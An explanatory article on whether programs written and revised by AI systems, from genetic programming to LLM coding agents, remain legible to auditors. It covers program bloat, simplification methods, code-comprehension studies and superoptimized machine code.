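# Does legibility survive when a system writes and revises its own programs?

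## What legibility means and how a system comes to write its own programs

Some AI systems write programs. One may evolve a formula that fits a table of measurements, while another may write thousands of lines of Python for a company's website. A self-written program is a program, rule set or proof produced by an AI system rather than a person. Some of these systems also revise what they wrote earlier, and a few edit the code they run on.

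Because these systems produce text in a formal language, many people have hoped they would be easier to audit than neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. An audit is an inspection by someone other than the maker to find out whether a system will behave acceptably.

Legibility is the extent to which a competent reader can learn from a program's text, in a realistic amount of time, what the program does and why. It matters to anyone who must vouch for a system or challenge it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) describe a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learned model. The attorney may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if a small fact about the client were different. The definition includes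 a time limit because a patient reader with no deadline can trace almost any program, but the attorney has to prepare for a hearing.

Software researchers sometimes use "legibility" more narrowly. In *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021) use "legibility" only for visual matters such as spacing and indentation, and "readability" for structure and naming, though they acknowledge that researchers in their field use the terms interchangeably. The broad sense of "legibility" covers both the visual matters and the structure and naming.

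### Lipton's three notions

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates several meanings of "interpretability", three of which concern how a model works. *Simulatability* means that a person given the input and the model can work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch in a decision tree stands for patients with high blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. Linear models have it because training can be proven to converge to a unique solution, but no such proof exists for deep neural networks.

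Lipton wrote about predictive models, but simulatability and decomposability apply unchanged to programs. Systems that write programs mostly lack algorithmic transparency, since they tend to rely on random search or a neural network. Knowing how a program was produced therefore gives an auditor little assurance, and the auditor has to rely on the program's text.

Lipton argues that no format is inherently transparent. Human cognition is limited, so a model in any notation can become too large for a person to work through in "reasonable time". Unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single output. Slack and colleagues show a decision tree in which one input takes 17 operations to process and another takes 32. Someone who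 checks either path learns nothing about the branches that neither input reached.

The same researchers tested simulatability by giving about 1,000 people online three kinds of model, trained on made-up data with two to five variables, and asking them to work out the output by hand. Of the 930 usable respondents, 77% were right for the decision tree, 64% for logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and 60% for a very small neural network. They then changed the input slightly and asked for the new output without a full recalculation. Accuracy stayed at 77% for trees but fell to 54% for networks, which is statistically no better than guessing.

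So the common belief that trees are easier to read than networks has some support. But nearly a quarter of respondents got the tree wrong, and people struggled with the largest networks, which had around 100 operations, fewer than a modest loop in an ordinary program performs.

### Seeing, following, predicting and judging

When people say they can read a program, they may mean that they can see its text, follow it line by line, predict what it will do, or judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. To illustrate the differences, suppose that a learning system has used hospital records to write a short function that decides which pneumonia patients to admit.

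```python
def admit(patient):
    score = patient["age"] // 10
    if patient["asthma"]:
        score = score - 3
    return score >= 5
```

*Seeing* the text means having these five lines on the screen. Outsiders often can't see it, because the owner only lets them send inputs and collect outputs.

*Following* it means working through a case. The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so a 62-year-old patient starts with a score of 6. If the patient has asthma, the score falls to 3, which is below 5, and the answer is no.

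*Predicting* requires a statement about every patient, including those the reader has not tried. A little algebra shows that this five-line function admits people without asthma from the age of 50, and people with asthma only from the age of 80. With five thousand lines, a reader may be able to follow any given line and still have no such summary.

*Judging* requires information that is not in the program's text. By this point a reader knows that the function turns away a 75-year-old with asthma, but needs some medical knowledge to object. Lipton recounts a similar real case, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which a model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, the patients might have lost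 the treatment that had kept them alive. To catch this problem, a reader needs either knowledge of the field or a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, separate from how it does it.

Some evidence suggests that following code and explaining it are separate skills. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports an earlier analysis by Kasto and colleagues of answers in a first-year Java exam. Several measures of code complexity correlated with how well students traced code to its output, but none correlated significantly with how well they explained the code's purpose in plain English. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of code reading and likewise hold that tracing a program, summarising its goal and remembering its text require different abilities. In 37% of the studies, the tasks exercised only one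 ability.

### Four kinds of system that write programs

**Genetic programming** (GP) starts from a population of random programs, scores each on the task, and makes new programs from the better ones. Crossover swaps pieces between two parents, and mutation alters a piece at random. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) used a typical set-up in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. Each program was a formula stored as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations at the forks, and a population of 1,000 evolved for 100 generations. They capped the trees at 100 nodes, reasoning that nobody could interpret a larger one. Such caps also limit bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in score.

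**Program synthesis** is the automatic construction of a program from examples, a specification or a score. Given that "Ada Lovelace" should become "Lovelace, A." and "Alan Turing" should become "Turing, A.", a synthesizer searches a small language of text operations for a program that gets both right. Many programs will, but they may handle a three-part name differently. Anyone who can read the chosen program can work out what it does with such a name, even though the examples don't cover it. Genetic programming (GP) also fits the definition, but researchers usually keep the names separate because most synthesizers search systematically or use a trained model to guide the search, instead of breeding programs.

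**Rule learners** take labelled examples and return if-then rules. Some work on plain tables, while others learn relations. Given a list of parents and their children and a few known grandparents, a relational learner can find the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. This rule is close to an English sentence, and symbolic systems get much of their reputation for readability from examples this small.

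**Coding agents** are the newest kind and by far the most prolific. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system, built on an LLM, that pursues software goals by acting in a development environment. The LLM reads files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The harness, which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model, turns it into an agent. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) uses "harness" as shorthand for everything in an AI agent except the model.

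*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) found people using "harness" to mean the whole product or the rig that tests it. The narrower meaning matters for legibility because a harness is text that people can read, unlike the model inside it.

### Three loops

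A system can *write* programs, it can *revise* programs that it wrote before, and it can *modify itself* by revising the code that runs it. Discussions of "self-improving AI" often slide from one to another. Zhou and colleagues draw the line between revision and self-modification with some notation. At round *t* they describe an agent as

A<sub>t</sub> = (S<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>)

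where S<sub>t</sub> is its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H<sub>t</sub> its architecture, which includes the harness, and θ<sub>t</sub> the weights of the model. Work on a task yields a piece of software, z<sub>t</sub>, along with a record of the agent's actions and feedback such as test results. Changing z<sub>t</sub>, however many times, is only task solving. An agent counts as self-evolving if it uses the experience to change some part of A<sub>t</sub>, keeps the change, uses it in later work and does better as a result.

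Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of revision, since it searches over candidate algorithms without changing the system that does the searching. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a self-modifying agent that picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, edits that version's source code and tests the result on coding tasks.

The three loops raise different difficulties for a reader. When a system only writes a program, she has one text to understand. When it revises the program, her understanding goes out of date, and to read only the latest edit, she must already know the previous version. (GP also revises programs within a single run, but readers see only the survivors.) When the system modifies itself, she also can no longer rely on what she had learned about its habits, such as which checks it runs before it hands over a program.

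Zhou and colleagues collected 108 methods by which coding agents update themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, counted before the end of the third quarter. They chose the methods by hand, so the counts can't be used to estimate how fast the field is growing. In 94 of the methods, the main target is assets or architecture, which consist largely of text and code, and in the other 14 it is the weights. Most of the methods therefore mainly change material that a person could at least inspect.

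### How researchers measure legibility

Size is the cheapest measure: one counts lines of code, or nodes in a tree. Virgolin and colleagues checked how much it explains. They generated 1,000 random formulas, put multiple-choice questions about them online and collected 334 responses. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, which tests simulatability. Others tested decomposability, for instance by asking whether the formula stays bounded as one variable moves through a range. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted this estimate, in percent:

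score = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n*<sub>o</sub> − 3.4*n*<sub>nao</sub> − 4.5*n*<sub>naoc</sub>

Here *ℓ* is the number of components in the formula, *n*<sub>o</sub> the number of operations, *n*<sub>nao</sub> the number of operations beyond plain arithmetic, such as a sine, and *n*<sub>naoc</sub> the number of times one of those sits directly inside another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while wrapping a cosine around an existing sine lowers it by 8.6, so two formulas of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. The fit explains only about half of the variation, and the trees were at most four levels deep, so it doesn't show how hard a program of ten thousand lines would be to read.

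Measures of branching are meant to show how tangled a program is rather than how large it is. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. Cognitive Complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow and more points for nesting. The two can rank code differently. A loop with a condition inside it adds 2 to the cyclomatic score and 3 to the cognitive score, while a simple switch with three cases adds 3 to the cyclomatic score and 1 to the cognitive score.

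Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten studies, with 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. Cognitive Complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people took and at only −0.13 with whether they got the answer right. They think this is probably because people slow down on difficult code until they are sure. An auditor with a fixed number of hours cannot slow down like this for a whole system.

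Even this is a good result by the field's standards. The same paper cites a test of 121 other metrics in which none correlated significantly with understanding, and *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) still describes the match between classical metrics and human understanding as limited. One reason is that classical metrics can miss the loss of a meaningful name. Renaming "asthma" to "x7" in the admission function would leave its line count and branching scores unchanged, but readers would no longer know to ask a doctor about it. A single score can also hide what kinds of problems the code has. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), which built a benchmark of 2,735 programming tasks, found that LLM-written and human-written code were about equally readable overall but had different problems.

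A more direct approach is to test people. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method unaided and another with an LLM's help (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). The researchers then planted errors in both methods, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Errors found | Time per error (model estimate) | Wrong markings |
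|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 s | 2.4% |
| Written with an LLM | 80% | 41.6 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 s | 12.7% |

An auditor is normally in the same position as the participants in the last row, who missed a third of the errors in a single method with its description beside it. Memory partly explains the gap between the rows. Participants attributed 59% of the errors they found in their own code to remembering what they had written, compared with 34% in the LLM-assisted code. A comprehension score therefore depends on both the reader and the text, so a good score from the person who built a program does not show that a stranger would understand it as well.

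Such tests are also small. Wyrich and colleagues (2022) surveyed 95 studies in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* and found a median of 34 participants. Just over half used only students. The code snippets had to be short enough to understand in one sitting, and the paper's examples range from 3 to 100 lines. None of the 95 studies examined what comprehension leads to, so they did not test whether people who understand a program better also judge it better.

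The last measure is the time a newcomer needs to make a correct change, and it comes closest to real programming work. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. In the first stage, people added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new people extended those solutions without AI help, and the researchers found no significant difference in time or code quality, whether or not the original code was written with AI. That is decent evidence against the fear that AI assistance makes code harder to work on, though the trial dates from late 2024 and largely predates coding agents. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because a maintainer knows what she has come to change and can ignore the rest. If asked to add a blood-pressure test to the admission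 function, she could do it correctly in two minutes without questioning the line on asthma.

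## Bloat: programs that grow without doing more

Researchers began to notice bloat in genetic programming (GP) in the early 1990s. The average program would stay about the same size for some generations, then grow rapidly while scores barely changed. Growth alone isn't bloat, because a run starts from small random programs that may have to grow before they can solve the task.

Bloat makes a program harder to read by making it longer. Each piece is as easy to read as before, but there may be thousands of pieces, and the reader can't tell at a glance which ones matter.

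### An evolved expression, reduced by hand

Suppose GP evolved the expression below from a table of measurements with columns x and y. Operators come first, so `(+ x 3)` means x + 3, and `(if (> y 0) x x)` returns x if y is above 0 and x otherwise.

```
(+ (+ (* x x)
      (* (- y y)
         (* (+ x 3) (+ y x))))
   (if (> y 0) x x))
```

It has 22 nodes, counting each operation, variable and number. To reduce it, start with `(- y y)`, which is always 0. Anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so the 11-node piece that begins with `(* (- y y)` adds nothing to `(* x x)`. Striking it out, along with the plus sign that joined the two, leaves 10 nodes. The conditional gives x in either case, so a single x can replace its six nodes. Five nodes remain:

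```
(+ (* x x) x)
```

This is x² + x. Researchers call pieces with no effect on the output *introns*, after the stretches of a gene that don't code for protein. *Simplification of genetic programs* (Javed, Gobet and Lane, 2022) gives the same kind of conditional as an example, and notes that a human would be very unlikely to write it, but GP picks operators at random and can easily produce one. A reader of the long version would reasonably think the result depends on y, and would have to do the algebra to find out that it doesn't.

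The useless pieces differ in whether changing them can affect the output. Crossover could replace `(* (+ x 3) (+ y x))` with anything and the output would stay the same. But if `(- y y)` became `(- y x)`, those seven nodes would start to affect the output. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, therefore uses "intron" only for code that cannot affect the output however it is changed, and calls a piece like `(- y y)`, whose value is the same for every input, a *constant*.

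### Why programs grow

One explanation, which Langdon traces to Andrew Singleton, is that useless code protects useful code from crossover. Crossover picks a random node in one parent and replaces it, along with everything below it, with a piece of another parent. Suppose that 10 of a tree's nodes affect its output. If the tree has 20 nodes, crossover picks one of those 10 in 50% of cases, and the child will often score worse. If the tree has 100 nodes, crossover picks one of them in only 10% of cases. The two trees have the same score, so selection picks them equally often, but more of the larger tree's children escape damage. If those proportions held for five generations, 59% of the larger tree's lines of descent would be undamaged, against 3% of the smaller tree's. Large trees therefore take over, even though their extra nodes don't improve their score.

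Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, found some support for the idea that useless code protects programs from damage. They had expected more crossover to produce more bloat, but trees grew larger when mutation was frequent and crossover rare. They think mutation did more damage on their tasks, which made useless code more valuable as protection. They also point out that this protection makes code hard to improve.

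**Removal bias** concerns the size of the pieces that crossover swaps. For a child to keep its parent's score, the removed piece must normally lie inside useless code, so it can't be larger than the useless region. The inserted piece can be any size, as the lecture slides *GP & Bloat* note. In the expression above, a random cut inside the seven-node intron removes an average of 2.4 nodes, while a random piece from an identical partner averages 4. A child that keeps its parent's score this way is therefore about 1.6 nodes larger than its parent on average, and its own children start from that larger size.

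William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed an explanation based on counting programs. Above a certain size, the distribution of scores is about the same for programs of any length. There are vastly more long programs than short ones, so there are also vastly more long programs with any given score. A tree with two two-input operations can have 2 shapes, while a tree with ten can have 16,796, before counting the choices of operations and variables. Once a run stops finding better programs, it keeps finding new versions of its best one, and most of those are long.

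**Crossover bias**, which Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007, explains bloat without relying on useless code. If two nine-node parents exchange a seven-node piece for a single variable, their children have 3 and 15 nodes. The average is still nine, but three nodes are too few to express x² + x, so selection discards the small child and keeps the large one. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones. Selection keeps removing the tiny ones, so the average size rises.

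Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation that any such explanation has to satisfy. Let μ(*t*) be the average program size in generation *t*, and let *p*(*ℓ*, *t*) be the probability that selection picks a program of size *ℓ* as a parent. If crossover treats both parents alike, the expected average in the next generation is

E[μ(*t* + 1)] = Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *ℓ* · *p*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Suppose that half of a population has 10 nodes and half has 30, for an average of 20. If selection picks a 30-node parent 60% of the time, the next average should be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22. With Φ(*ℓ*, *t*) for the share of programs that now have size *ℓ*, the expected change is

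E[μ(*t* + 1) − μ(*t*)] = Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *ℓ* · (*p*(*ℓ*, *t*) − Φ(*ℓ*, *t*))

In the equation, crossover affects average size only by influencing which sizes score well. Average size can rise only if selection picks long programs more often than their share of the population, or short ones less often. This fits an early result by Walter Tackett, which Banzhaf and Bakurov cite, that programs don't bloat if selection doesn't depend on score. The equation can't be used to tell which of the four explanations is right, and researchers still have no single theory that explains all the observations. Several of the mechanisms may well operate in the same run.

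### Langdon's long runs

Most GP runs last about a hundred generations. Langdon studied what happens after thousands, using a task small enough to make such long runs possible. The task, called the six-input multiplexer, uses two of its yes-or-no inputs as an address that selects which of the other four to output. There are only 64 possible input combinations, so the system can test each program on all of them and determine with certainty which code has no effect.

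He evolved populations of 500 trees without mutation. At generation 400, a typical tree with a perfect score had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. A hundred generations later, 141 of the 16,831 nodes in a similar tree did. At generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the code that affected the output fitted into 721 positions near the root across the whole population, and almost all the trees had 82 of those positions in common. A reader comparing two of these trees could find hundreds of thousands of differences, nearly all of them irrelevant to the output.

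The runs support the protection theory, but it needs a correction, because introns in Langdon's narrow sense were too rare to explain why crossover so seldom did damage. Constants around the effective code provided the rest of the protection, since changes below a constant did not affect the code above it. In the 500 generations after the whole population in a typical run first had a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code below a constant.

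This protection may also limit growth. If a tree has *s* nodes and an effective core of *k* nodes, a random cut hits the core with probability *k*/*s*. In a population of *N*, crossover hits a core about *N* × *k*/*s* times per generation. Once *s* exceeds *N* × *k*, this happens less than once per generation, so the programs tend to have the same score and selection has no differences to act on. Size then drifts up and down at random. For Langdon's first run, the threshold would be 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes.

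To test the idea, he ran ten populations of only 50 for 100,000 generations. He imposed no size limit, but expected growth to reach a natural one at about 25,000 nodes. The largest trees grew far beyond that, to between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but the populations later shrank. At the end, average tree size was between 0.01% and 6% of the maximum, and the median size over the whole experiment was about 42,500 nodes. The natural limit seems to be real but very loose, so it does little to keep programs small enough to read. Only two of the ten runs ever solved the task.

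Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, moved to a task with continuous values, matching the polynomial *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*² at 48 points. Program size grew roughly as a power of the number of generations. The curve fitted to the first run was 8.65 × *g*<sup>1.2</sup>, where *g* is the number of generations. This gives about 140 nodes at generation 10 and 34,000 at generation 1,000.

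| Population | Runs | Generations reached | Largest tree (nodes) | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 15 million | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 400 million | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1 million | 397 million | 1.3 to 2.1 |

All ten runs with the largest population stopped because they hit a size limit, and seven of the eleven with the smallest population ran out of memory. Some of this growth was not bloat by the strict definition, because errors kept falling, in smaller and smaller steps, and some runs were still finding improvements after hundreds of thousands of generations. But a person can write the polynomial with 19 nodes, as *x* · *x* · (*x* − 1) · (*x* − 1) · (*x* + 1) · (*x* + 1). Reading the largest evolved tree nonstop at one node per second would take more than 12 years. Evolved trees also tend to be shaped like random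 ones, with a depth of about √(2π × size), so the largest would be about 50,000 levels deep.

### Penalties, quotas and pruning

The simplest way to limit this growth is to cap program size, as Virgolin and colleagues did at 100 nodes. But many implementations replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents already close to the cap are the most likely to have oversized children, so they are copied most often, and the population fills up with programs just below the cap.

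**Parsimony pressure** is a penalty on size. Selection works with

adjusted score = *f*(*x*) − *c* · *ℓ*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the program's original score, *ℓ*(*x*) its size, and *c* the price of one node. Everything depends on *c*. Here are four imaginary programs under three penalties:

| Size | Score | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.44 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 45.6 | 40 |
| 20 | 56 | 54 | 47.2 | 36 |
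| 30 | 58 | 55 | 44.8 | 28 |
| 40 | 64 | 60 | 46.4 | 24 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per node, the largest program still wins and growth continues. With a penalty of 1, the smallest wins despite having the worst score, and a run would tend towards tiny, useless programs. The middle value comes from a rule by Poli and McPhee, *c* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / Var(*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is size and *f* is score. This is the slope of the line that best fits score against size, so the penalty per node equals the score that an extra node typically adds. For these four programs the covariance is 55 and the variance is 125, which gives 0.44.

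*Parsimony Pressure Made Easy* (Poli and McPhee, 2013) explains why the penalty works by rewriting the size evolution equation to show its link with Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. When parents reproduce in proportion to their scores, the expected change in average size is proportional to the covariance between size and score. The penalty brings that covariance to zero, so programs should not grow on average. The system has to recalculate *c* in every generation because sizes and scores keep changing. In runs of 500 generations on the multiplexer task, the penalty kept average size near its starting value, with slight drift.

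**Operator equalisation** sets quotas instead. As Javed and colleagues describe it, the system sorts programs into buckets by size and gives each bucket a capacity. A population of 500 might have 200 places for programs of up to 20 nodes, 200 for those of 21 to 40 and 100 for anything larger. Each new generation must stay within these limits, so large programs can exist but can't displace the smaller ones. Some versions adjust the capacities during the run. Researchers who tested two versions found that they kept GP essentially free of bloat.

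These methods all intervene in the search. Another option is to let programs grow and prune the best one afterwards, as in the worked example. John Koza, the founder of GP, did this to make his results understandable. Later researchers increasingly simplified programs during the run to save memory and time, but Javed and colleagues argue that the field should return to simplifying for understanding. If the only goal is to understand the final program, they recommend simplifying after the run, which can't disturb the search.

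They distinguish *exact* simplification, which preserves what a program does, from *approximate* simplification, which may change it. Algebraic rules such as "anything times 0 is 0" are exact, but they miss many simplifications because two expressions can agree on every input without any rule in the list connecting them. Approximate methods catch more. If a program adds 0.000001 to 300,000,000, dropping the small number hardly changes the result, though the two expressions are not algebraically equal. When a large subtree calculates the small number, dropping it can make the program much shorter.

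### The part of the program that acts

Banzhaf and Bakurov's method compares subtrees by their outputs instead of their formulas. It runs the program on the training data and records the output of every subtree. When two subtrees give the same outputs to five decimal places, the smaller can replace the larger, and the process repeats until no such pairs remain. For example, 3 × *x* can replace *x* + *x* + *x* in a different branch of the tree. In an approximate version, the outputs only have to be close.

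They borrowed two terms from biology. The *genotype* is the whole tree, which crossover and mutation alter, and the *phenotype* is the part that determines the program's behaviour. They evolved populations of 100 trees for 100 generations on five real datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete, with 30 runs and no limit on tree depth.

The exact phenotypes were on average two to three times smaller than the full trees, and approximate phenotypes were 10 to 20 times smaller. Approximation improved the average program's score but hurt the best programs, which are the ones people would want to read. When approximated, the best program of each generation showed virtually no improvement over the run. In one example, exact simplification removed a branch multiplied by zero, while rougher approximations cut the program to a single node, too crude to be useful.

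The twentyfold reduction is therefore mostly unavailable for the programs that matter, and an auditor would have to work with the two- or threefold one. Langdon's runs allowed a far larger reduction, since only 111 of 15,495 nodes affected the output. The tasks and run lengths differ too much for a direct comparison, but bloat clearly isn't always dead code that a tool can remove. Banzhaf and Bakurov also saw signs that the exact phenotypes kept growing after about 20 generations. Even Langdon's 111 nodes exceed the 100 that Virgolin and colleagues considered the most anyone could interpret.

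A further problem for an auditor is that "exact" here means exact on the training data. Suppose a hospital's records included no patients with asthma. The line about asthma in the pneumonia function from the previous section would then never change an output, and a method of this kind could delete it. The shorter function would agree with the original on every recorded patient but differ for some later patients with asthma. Langdon's multiplexer avoids this problem only because its 64 test cases cover every possible input.

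There is also no evidence that people understand the reduced programs better. Banzhaf and Bakurov call them much more interpretable because they are smaller, but did not test any readers. The survey by Javed and colleagues reports no reader test of a simplification method either. Most of the studies it covers count nodes, and two measure running time. The closest study it mentions is a questionnaire by Virgolin and colleagues, but the respondents read random formulas, not evolved programs before and after pruning. Javed and colleagues also cite experiments with simple games in which machine-made explanations helped people only at a suitable level of complexity, and they call it an open question whether the same holds for GP programs. A program of 111 nodes is very likely easier to read than one of 15,495, but the benefit of a reduction from, say, 300 nodes to 120 is much less obvious.

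### When an LLM makes the mutations

In newer evolutionary systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, an LLM writes the changes. It doesn't cut programs at random points, so removal bias and crossover bias have no obvious counterpart. Programs might still grow because there are more long programs than short ones with the same score, and these systems also select for score and often don't penalise length.

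*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data so far. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks with five LLMs. The 16 tasks are six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the dataset keeps the full text of all 10,672 programs with their ancestry, prompts and scores.

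The programs did not bloat on the scale seen in genetic programming. The best program at the end of a run had a median length of 1.33 times the starting program on the mathematical tasks and about 1.0 times on the contest problems. (The paper counts 59 mathematical and 62 contest runs in one place, and 65 and 56 in another.) The mathematical programs gained settings faster than lines, with the number of numerical constants growing to 1.70 times the starting number.

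These runs were short, however. The median winner was only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems, since most of the other edits led to dead ends. A GP lineage in Langdon's experiments went through thousands of crossovers. We can't infer how a program's length would change over six hundred edits from six that together add a third to it. The contest programs also started out large, which left less need for growth. EvoTrace studies single programs that a search tries to improve, so it is weak evidence about codebases that agents extend over many tasks.

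The researchers did find another kind of waste. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the LLM added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. This share rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992` was replaced by `0.99988`, came back within five iterations, then disappeared and returned again. The paper's main text describes all these lines as exact copies, but according to the appendix, the figure also counts lines that came back with different numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. Any such cases would put the share of exact copies below 30%, but the paper doesn't report that share separately.

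This recycling makes the edit history longer but leaves the program about the same length. Someone who reads only the final version can ignore it, but a reviewer who checks every edit has to read the same line when the system deletes it and again when the system restores it, and may look for a reason each time.

There may often be little reason for a program's particular wording. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run and gave an LLM each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and almost never matched the original text, yet they reached a median of 76% of the original's score. Much of a program's wording is evidently just one of many versions that would have done nearly as well.

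A program's constants can be just as arbitrary. The team used another LLM to sort the edits into nine types, and it agreed well with a human who labelled 200 of them blind. The most frequent type was adjusting numbers. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer: adding or removing an outside library, making the code more efficient, or replacing a core part of the algorithm. The team also took programs from the middle of runs and let a standard tuning method try 24 settings of their numbers. Tuning matched or beat the best program of the entire run in 13 of the 15 cases compared. So late in a run on these mathematical tasks, much of the change a reader sees is numerical adjustment that a simple tuner could have done.

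A reader also can't rely on the score that guided the search to judge how good an evolved program is. When the team rescored 30 contest runs on hidden tests, nine had ended with a worse program than they started with, even though their public scores had risen. On one problem, one framework gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and another lost 1,610.

EvoTrace can't separate the LLM's own habits from the effects of selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection by having an LLM mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepting every valid result. The program was written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. To compare structures, they reduced each program to a skeleton, so "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" becomes "if (test), (action), otherwise (action)".

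Across 150 such chains, with 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain visited about 10 skeletons. Starting from the same programs, classical GP mutation visited about 143. In 87% of the LLM chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Some chains alternated between two programs for most of their length.

The prompt's wording strongly affected the number of skeletons, in ways that were hard to predict. A request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 on average, almost as many as classical GP, while a request for a program "with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. The number also varied by model, from a single skeleton in Claude Sonnet 4's most repetitive chain to 225 in the most varied chain from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on. Chains still usually drifted towards a few forms, but the exact numbers may not carry over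 to other settings, because most of the seven model configurations used small models, each ran only once per prompt, and the toy language is very different from Python.

A chain that keeps returning to the same ten skeletons can't grow without limit, which may partly explain why LLM-driven search has shown so little bloat. The repetition could also help a reader, who only has to learn a few skeletons. But most of the variation in these chains was in details the skeleton leaves out. A program that turns left at a wall has the same skeleton as one that turns right, and a reader who recognises the skeleton and skims the rest could easily miss the difference.

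## Does a short program make a readable one?

Parsimony pressure and the other remedies for bloat make programs shorter, on the assumption that shorter programs are easier to read. If length were the main obstacle to reading a program, the shortest possible program for a task should be the easiest to read. In the 1980s Henry Massalin built a tool that finds such programs for very small tasks.

### A sign function in four instructions

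*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a search for the shortest machine code that computes the same function as a given piece of machine code. The tool tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on. Nearly all candidates fail on the first few test inputs, so it could test 50,000 per second, and Massalin checked the survivors by hand. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, which limited the tool to programs of about a dozen instructions.

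One of its results is for the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time turned this function into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin thought that most programmers would need eight, and clever ones six, using comparisons and jumps. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparisons or jumps:

```
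add.l  d0, d0     d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l d1, d1     d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0         d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1, d1     d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

Here d0 and d1 are registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1. The carry is a single bit. Each instruction sets it to 1 if an addition pushes a bit out of the register or a subtraction has to borrow, and to 0 otherwise. These are the values after each instruction for three inputs:

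| After | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0, d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1, d1` | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1, d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

A negative number has a 1 in its top bit, and doubling pushes that bit into the carry. The second line subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, leaving −1 for negative inputs and 0 for all others. The third line negates d0 only for the effect on the carry, which becomes 1 for any input except zero because negating a nonzero number requires a borrow. The last line doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for negative inputs, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for positive inputs.

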